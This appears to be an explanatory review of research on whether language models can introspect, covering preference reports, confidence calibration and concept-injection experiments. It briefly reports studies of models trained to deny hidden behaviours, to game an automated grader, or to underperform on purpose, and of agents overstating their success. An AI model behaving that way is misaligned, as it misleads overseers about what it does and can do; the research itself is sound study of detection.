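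If a model's choices and its reports about them both draw on the same stored preference, the reports will change when fine-tuning changes that preference. This would be enough for many purposes, such as checking what a fine-tuning run has done to a model's tastes. But the report would be wrong when a choice departs from the stored preference. Suppose a model has learned to prefer noisy hotels for Prometheus, but something in a prompt makes it pick a quiet one just once. A report based on the stored preference would still give noise as the main attraction. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored self-knowledge is likely to break down in unfamiliar situations for this reason, since training can't supply a description for every context. Experiments that alter activations during the run are needed to test whether a model can notice such a departure as it happens.

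### Training the readout

If a model has learned a preference but reports it poorly, training it to report better should help, and Plunkett and colleagues found that it does. They trained their models on the correct attribute weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. For new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, respectively. The highest correlation that researchers have found for people reporting how they weigh such attributes is about 0.80.

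In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this to behaviours described in ordinary language. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known quirks, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to any of the copies, made it describe its quirk. On quirks the adapter hadn't been trained on, accuracy rose with model size, from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

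The adapter also worked on models trained to deny their own behaviour. On a benchmark of 56 such models, it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. With the adapter, another model reported 16 of 52 tricks it had learned for pleasing an automated grader, up from 2, but it never reported that their aim was to get high scores. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, 15.8% of replies from models without that trait falsely claimed it, compared with 33.0% of replies from models that had it.

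High scores on such tests don't prove access to anything internal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites work in which a system solved standard tests of this type without access to the target model's internals. For this reason, Shenoy and colleagues tried to remove incidental clues from the fine-tuning data. Unlike Atkinson and colleagues, however, they didn't trace the reports back to the weights that cause the behaviour.

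*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that needs no correct descriptions. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own name and chance of heads. The model also learned to state the bias of half the coins, but for the rest it saw only strings of flips. It could imitate those coins well but couldn't say how biased they were. The researchers then rewarded the model whenever its stated bias for a coin fitted the flips it produced in a separate conversation. On ten coins left out of this stage, *R*² (the share of the variation in the actual biases that the stated ones account for) rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as good a result as telling the model the true biases of the other coins.

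The same reward can also change a model's behaviour to fit its description of itself. Pres and colleagues had a model write rules for how it handles risky requests and then, in one version of the training, kept the rules fixed and trained the model to follow them. Its failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. The rules became more accurate because the model started to follow them, which doesn't require any ability to introspect.

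## Whether it can answer a question correctly

A model's preferences depend only on its weights. The weights also determine whether it holds an answer to a question, meaning that it gives the same answer each time someone asks, but whether that answer is correct depends on the world.

A model's confidence and the correctness of its answers usually go together, because models learn from what people write and much of that is true. But the connection depends entirely on the text. Suppose people in two possible worlds have written exactly the same things about some fact, and what they wrote is true in one world and false in the other. A model trained in either world could end up with the same weights. It would then process the question in the same way and be just as confident in the world where its answer is wrong.

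Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created such mistakes on purpose. They generated 40,000 documents consistent with a false claim, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then generally acted on the false claims in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Warning it in the prompt that its recent training contained a falsehood, and asking it to reason from first principles, only slightly reduced how often it gave the false answer. When a second model pointed out contradictions, the fine-tuned model often argued back, citing details from the invented documents.

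In the model's activations, many of these claims looked similar to real knowledge. But claims that contradict basic science or history, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, looked different and held up less well when challenged. A model may therefore be able to detect a falsehood that conflicts with much else it has learned, but an isolated and plausible one can leave no internal sign of error.

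### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. It discriminates if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

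Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of its six right answers | 60% | 99% |
| Confidence in each of its four wrong answers | 60% | 90% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | 35.4 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.324 |

The Brier score in the last row combines the two qualities. If *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

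*B* = (1/*n*) Σ(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

and lower is better. For model Y this is [6(0.99 − 1)² + 4(0.90 − 0)²] / 10 ≈ 0.324.

Model X is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes, even after they have marked some of its answers. Model Y is badly overconfident, giving 99% to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones. X has the better Brier score, but Y is more useful to anyone who has marked a few of its answers, because they will notice what the two numbers mean. This correction requires an answer key, since the model itself supplies only the ranking.

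### Predicting success before answering

The best-known early study of this is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the options were lettered. The researchers then trained models to estimate their own probability of answering an open question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". An extra output added to the model learned to predict the label from the question alone.

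On new trivia questions, a 52-billion-parameter model's estimates of whether it could answer correctly were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Kadavath and colleagues also tested such estimates on other tasks, with and without training on graded answers to those tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on all four |
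|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |

The arithmetic row resembles model Y. After training on trivia alone, the estimates ranked arithmetic questions very well, but their Brier score was more than four times the score after training on arithmetic. On missing words, nearly all the estimates were low, which gave a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from estimating 50% every time. Some of the ranking ability carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but good calibration mostly required marked answers from the same kind of task.

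The estimate also changed with the context. The model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for maths problems also raised the estimate, and hints that led to wrong answers partly misled the model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish between the truth and what humans say.

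### Knowing itself or knowing the question

A model could score well on these tests by recognising hard questions. An obscure date is hard for any model, so a model can predict that it will probably get the date wrong without using any information specific to itself. Kadavath and colleagues tried to distinguish this from self-knowledge with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different training data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

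On the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average estimate of its own chance of being right was 46.3%, compared with 40.8% on the 826 that only model B answered correctly. B's average was 47.7% on the questions only B got right and 40.9% on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by about six points.

They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. *Looking Inward* later used a similar cross-prediction test for behaviour. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's successes equally well, at 0.863. The evidence for self-knowledge was therefore mixed, and any advantage a model had in predicting its own successes was small.

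In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a reason why such an advantage is hard to see. They used three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict, before it answered, whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations, and the others used those of a different model reading the same question.

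Over all the questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over other models' activations in predicting whether it would answer correctly. Only Gemma's had a clear lead, on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictor of whether the other two models would answer correctly, which suggests that they were more informative about the questions.

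Models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe that perfectly predicted which factual questions Llama would get right, but had no information about Qwen, would still be correct for Qwen about 80% of the time. An outside probe can therefore do well on Qwen by predicting whether Llama will be right, which can hide whatever extra information Qwen's own activations contain.

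Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on disputed questions, where one model was right and the other wrong. They trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disputed ones could learn to predict whether the outside model was right and then give the opposite answer. The model's own activations now gave better predictions on disputed factual questions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but they gave no consistent advantage on disputed maths problems.

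The advantage on factual questions is real but small. With a 32-billion-parameter model added as a further rival, the lead in AUROC, averaged over layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034, and two of the nine differences were no longer statistically significant. The paper's headline figure of about 5% is the lead as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Those percentages imply that the probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, compared with roughly 0.75 on all questions. Most of what the probes picked up was therefore information about the question that other models also have.

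The difference between facts and maths makes sense if the private information is about memory. Which obscure facts a model retains depends on the details of its training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends largely on the problem. Consistent with this, the factual advantage was absent in early layers and appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. But these results come from probes on small models from 2024 and 2025, and although they show that the information is present, they don't show that a model can report it.

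### Familiar but wrong

Much of the signal that probes detect seems to be familiarity. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance. Familiarity is a reasonable guide to whether a model has an answer, but it doesn't always indicate whether that answer is true.

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together. The same association gives the right answer to other questions, such as where Obama began his political career. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for errors of this type among 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its answer probabilities changed. They classed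 a wrong answer as an association error if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average. They found 1,406 association errors and 7,381 other errors.

Methods for detecting errors from internal signals worked well on the other errors, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUROCs on association errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. After being trained to decline, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to the other errors, but only 33% of those that had led to association errors. Some of the resemblance between association errors and right answers comes from the sorting method, which selects errors that rely heavily on the name. However, Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they disrupted parts of the computation that the sorting hadn't used.

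Association errors also make up a larger share of errors on the subjects users are likely to ask about. They accounted for about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, and nearly 30% on the most popular. A model's internal signals are therefore better at warning of errors about obscure subjects than about famous ones.

### From signal to stated confidence

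Even a good internal signal helps users only if it affects what the model writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers its stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training a model that had been mostly confident when wrong. After training, the model gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers. Both results suggest that much of the overconfidence arises when a model turns its internal estimate into stated confidence.

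Some models from early 2026 can judge fairly well whether they can answer a question correctly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored about 0.143, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

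The models had no way of answering a quarter of the questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The better models typically gave these questions a probability of 25%. Nothing in the run contains the kiosk's colour, but a model can still correctly report that it has no answer.

Whether a model declines to answer depends partly on how sure it has to be before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered wrongly on only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest share, 8%, presumably because it declines to answer so many questions.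 A low share of wrong answers may therefore reflect caution as much as self-knowledge.

### Predicting success at tasks

Models have more trouble predicting their success on tasks that take many steps than on trivia. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

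In a second experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if it completed the task and lost a dollar if it failed, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. Seeing its failures had made it more cautious overall, but its AUROC hadn't improved, so it was no better at telling which tasks it could do.

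Working on a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates either. In the third experiment, models fixed problems in real software and estimated their chance of success again after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. The models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others. The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

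Measurements on 2026 models show that overconfidence is common but not universal. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks predicted a success rate of 77%, when the true rate was 22%. Asking models to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best calibration. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had models rebuild existing programs and then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, guessing 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. But it and Sol both guessed about 70% for their attempts to rebuild PHP, which scored 7% and 14.5%.

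These studies were preliminary and covered one type of task, but the bias changed direction between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which matters for anyone trying to correct it. Subtracting 20 points from each model's estimates would have improved those of Opus 4.8 and worsened those of Opus 5. A model can report by introspection whether an answer comes readily and, to some extent, which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Converting those reports into a reliable probability requires graded answers from the same model on the same kind of task.

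Even well-calibrated probabilities don't show which individual answers rest on a false association or a mistaken source, because the model can produce those answers as readily as true ones. Someone has to check the answers against the facts. A model with a search tool can do some of this checking itself, but its answer then depends on whether the page it finds is right.

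## What is happening in its activations now

A model computes new activations in every conversation and doesn't keep them afterwards. Training can teach a model to describe a learned preference, because the preference stays in the weights, but no training text can describe the activations of a run that hasn't happened yet. Any true and specific report a model gives about those activations is either read from the activations themselves or inferred from the text in its context.

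A model can infer much about its activations from the text it is given, because the text largely determines them. Anyone who gives a model a recipe for bread can guess that some of its activations represent bread. To test whether a model reads its own activations, researchers therefore need cases where the text doesn't reveal the answer. They also need to find out what the activations contain without relying on the model's report.

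### How it added two numbers

A model's account of how it reached an answer can sound right and still be wrong. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The researchers had also traced which features inside the model (patterns in the activations that stand for something recognisable) contributed to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One produced a rough estimate of about 92. The other worked out only the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. The model reached 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a digit.

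Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without such a guide. Another model would probably have given the same explanation after reading only the question and the answer. The explanation was inaccurate and probably not grounded either, since the model would have given it even if it had added the numbers in a third way.

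The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so there may be more than two paths. But without it, researchers would have had little reason to doubt the model's explanation, because it was sensible and the answer was right. Researchers can check a model's report about its activations only if they have measured the activations or put something into them.

### Putting in a known concept

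Concept injection takes the second approach. In Lindsey's version, the model first reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records the activations at one layer just before the reply. Doing the same with many other words and averaging the results gives a baseline. Subtracting the baseline leaves a vector that represents roughly what is particular to bread:

*v* = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(other words)

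In a separate conversation, the model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. While the model processes the end of this prompt and writes its reply, the researcher adds the vector to the activations *h* at the chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token instead of thousands. If "bread" gives (5, 1, 2) and the other words average (3, 1, 3), then *v* is (2, 0, −1). With α = 2, the injection turns activations of (4, 6, 1) into (8, 6, −1).

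The researcher then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The prompt is the same on every trial, so nobody could tell from reading it whether the researcher has injected anything.

The last step is to count the hits, which are injected trials where the model says yes, and the false alarms, which are ordinary trials where it says yes. Hits mean little unless they are compared with false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. It claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of injected trials and 42% of ordinary ones.

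### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of Lindsey's trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 ordinary trials. Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers and at moderate strength, since very strong injections made the replies incoherent. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

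In one of the clearer examples, Lindsey made a vector from text in capital letters and injected it into the model, which wrote that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It wrote this before any other text that the injection could have influenced, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own words. Successful trials like this one meet three of Lindsey's four conditions, because the description is accurate, changes with the internal state, and doesn't depend on text the model has already written.

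The evidence for the fourth condition, that the model represents being in the state, is only indirect. Suppose a researcher injects a vector for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because the injection made that the most probable next word, without having recognised anything beforehand. A yes-or-no question about whether a concept was injected is harder to answer this way, because a vector for "love" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". So Morris and Plunkett, who raised the worry about causal bypassing, consider detection the strongest existing test against it.

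Much of what a model adds to its "yes" can't be checked. Opus 4.1 called the capital-letters thought "overly intense", but the experiment can't show whether that was accurate or the model was just repeating how people describe shouting.

The result also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes on 42% of injected trials and 20% of ordinary ones, and only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injection. If one run in a hundred contained an injection, a "yes" to this question would raise the probability from 1% to only

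(0.01 × 0.42) / (0.01 × 0.42 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 2%

Two other experiments test whether models confuse injected concepts with text. In one, Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. Models could often both copy the sentence correctly and name the injected word when asked what they were thinking about, so the injection wasn't simply overwriting what they read.

In the other, Lindsey edited the model's reply to contain an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, Opus 4.1 apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text. When the model said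 it had meant the word, its report was grounded in those activations but still false, because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the vector.

### Detecting without identifying

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, at many layers and strengths. The table shows the highest rate at any layer, excluding incoherent replies.

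| Model | Said it detected a thought | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. This is not what we would expect from a model that could read the concept dimly, which should sometimes answer with a related word, such as "toast" for bread.

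Lederman and Mahowald then changed how often Qwen named the injected concept, with less effect on how often it detected the injection. The prompt normally includes a short reply from the model, "Ok.", before the question. Replacing this reply with the concept itself, such as "Bread.", raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers.

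Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects that something is odd and then guesses what it is, and that the continuing injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, in which people make up plausible explanations of their own mental processes after the fact.

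The content of an injection does survive in the activations, though. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during only the first part of a conversation. They removed it before asking about it, so the model could use only the intermediate results it had stored for the earlier text. They gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and read its answer from a layer near the end of the network. With the best prompt, these answers carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, out of a possible 3.17. The model nearly always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread".

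Lederman and Mahowald object that an injected concept can linger and affect an answer without the model recognising it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

### Unusual or altered

A model might also say "yes" only because injection makes it more likely to say yes to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this fully explains the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where injection raised the probability of "yes" just as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such shift in Claude, and Lederman and Mahowald found little in their larger models.

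But Lederman and Mahowald also tried questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say it had received one itself. Even at a setting where this didn't happen, the injected Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims.

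In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by asking the model to locate an injected concept rather than answer yes or no. They injected the concept at one of ten labelled words and asked for the label, or "none". Averaged over several kinds of label, Gemma-3-12B was right 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. These figures are inflated because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. But a general tendency to say yes can't help a model choose between ten positions. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below 10%, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change.

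Singh and colleagues raise a different objection. The model's state is unusual on all of Lindsey's injected trials, where someone has altered the activations, and on none of the ordinary ones. A model could therefore get every trial right by detecting only that something is unusual, without detecting that its activations were altered. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

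When the only options were an injected thought or no interference, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B performed at least as well as Claude had on injected and ordinary trials. But they also often reported an injected thought on gaslight trials. This might have been because they couldn't choose manipulation through the prompt, so Singh and colleagues added it as a third option. Llama then did little better than chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported no interference. Gemma 3 27B, which had also roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, failed the three-way test too.

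A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They falsely told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept, and asked whether it could detect this. Qwen did about as well as when they correctly told it about an injection. Its answer seems to depend on whether something is unusual, while the wording of the question determines what cause it gives.

The reports still depend on the activations. Injected and ordinary trials have identical text, so only the activations can explain why the replies differ. The dispute is about what the reports show. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the change causes the report through processes inside the model and the model does more than put the change straight into words. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own state as its own, and they say that even passing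 their three-way test wouldn't prove that it does.

Under the working definition given earlier, a report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes. In these models, the report "something is unusual" meets that definition, but "someone has altered my activations" doesn't, because the models also produce it when nobody has. An engineer using these reports to check for tampering would first have to rule out odd prompts, and perhaps other disturbances such as reduced numerical precision.

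### A default of "no"

Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that fits this reading. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used a tool that splits the computation in later layers into features. Some of these features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection, so by default the model denies detecting anything.

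An injection activates many other features in the layers just after it. Some are specific to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", while others are general, such as features for interjections. Each is weak evidence that something is out of place. Together they suppress the gates, and the model can answer yes if they suppress them enough.

Macar and colleagues tested this by intervening on the gates. The model detected an injection 39.5% of the time, but only 10.1% of the time when they set the gates back to their normal values. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary one made the model report a thought up to 25.1% of the time, although none had been injected. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the concept 57.7%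 of the time with the gates suppressed and 46.2% with them reset. This is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

The gates respond to departures in many directions, as an anomaly detector should. If concepts were detected only because they happened to point in a direction that means "yes", a vector and its exact opposite couldn't both lead to detection. Yet for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors and its reverse both did. Checking whether the gaslight prompt suppresses the same gates would settle whether this mechanism responds the same way to both kinds of trial.

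Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in their task with ten positions. One group of heads affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still had the location.

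This mechanism develops during training, although nothing in the training describes it. Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. After training on examples of good replies, the model still reported a change in its activations as often when there was none as when there was one. It began to tell these cases apart only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer the better one. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, but training on only the better replies didn't work, and neither did swapping the better and worse ones. It isn't clear why learning to prefer one reply to another should help a model detect changes in its own activations.

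### Raising the detection rate

If a default "no" is hiding the signal, weakening it should produce more hits without many more false alarms. Several interventions do this.

| Change | Model | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction linked to refusing requests (Macar and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% to 63.8% | 0% to 7.3% |
| Adding a trained vector (Macar and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | up 74.7 points | stayed at 0% |
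| Explaining how introspection might work (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% to 39.9% | 0.2% to 0.8% |

Macar and colleagues trained the vector in the second row on labelled examples with 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. The vector is the same in every run, so it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected or which one. It must be helping the model use a signal it already has. The share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept also rose, by 54.7 points.

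The figures in the third row are average probabilities of the answer "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer can use stored results from earlier text. Filler of the same length and an upbeat text about gardening had much less effect.

They also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, which shows roughly what the model would say if it stopped at that layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then dropped sharply in the last two or three, so a researcher who looked only at the final answer could miss the signal.

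Explaining introspection to a model doesn't always help. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Even in Qwen, the highest accuracy, 84%, came from a prompt that gave a page of meaningless filler and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model might answer that question by naming whatever concept is most active, without detecting that anything has happened to it.

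Direct training can make such reports more reliable. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to report concepts injected at a single token. Before training, the model detected and named the concept on 1 of 240 trials. Afterwards, at the best injection strength, it detected and named 85% of concepts it hadn't trained on, with no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. At higher strengths it still detected 95% of injections but named as few as 55%. The test used only 20 new concepts. The trials without an injection also differed little from one another, since nothing distinguishes a "volcano" trial from a "cactus" trial when neither concept is injected. Rivera doesn't claim that the model represents its own state, as it may only have learned to match patterns in its activations.

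These results suggest that the information is often in the model's activations and that the main difficulty is reporting it, as with learned preferences. But the results all concern injected concepts, and Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or use. A model that has learned to report injected concepts may be no better at reporting how it adds two numbers.

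Models do not report every state that researchers inject. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected pain states changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still decode them at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could also learn to name these states without error. Without that training, however, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

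### Predicting labels from its own activations

Other researchers measure a model's activations without changing them. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues had models read short descriptions of actions, such as a parent telling a crying baby that they loved her. They recorded the activations *h* for each sentence and computed how far these lay along a chosen direction *d*:

*s* = *h* · *d*

Sentences with a high *s* got one label and those with a low *s* got the other. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each model some sentences with their labels and asked it to label another. The models did better than chance. Nobody had told the models about *h* or *d*, so Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could monitor their own activations.

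The labels come from the activations, which in turn come from the sentences. If *d* happens to separate kind acts from cruel ones, the model can find that pattern in the examples, as any reader could. In the first of two tests of this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels that the original study had used to find one of its directions. The resulting direction was still a real property of the activations, and a model with access to them could have learned it. But it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences, and accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

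The other control used the directions along which the activations varied most, which the original study had found without moral labels. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the sentences' tokens before any layer had processed them. With the same number of examples, the probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The model may still have been reading its activations, but the task doesn't require it.

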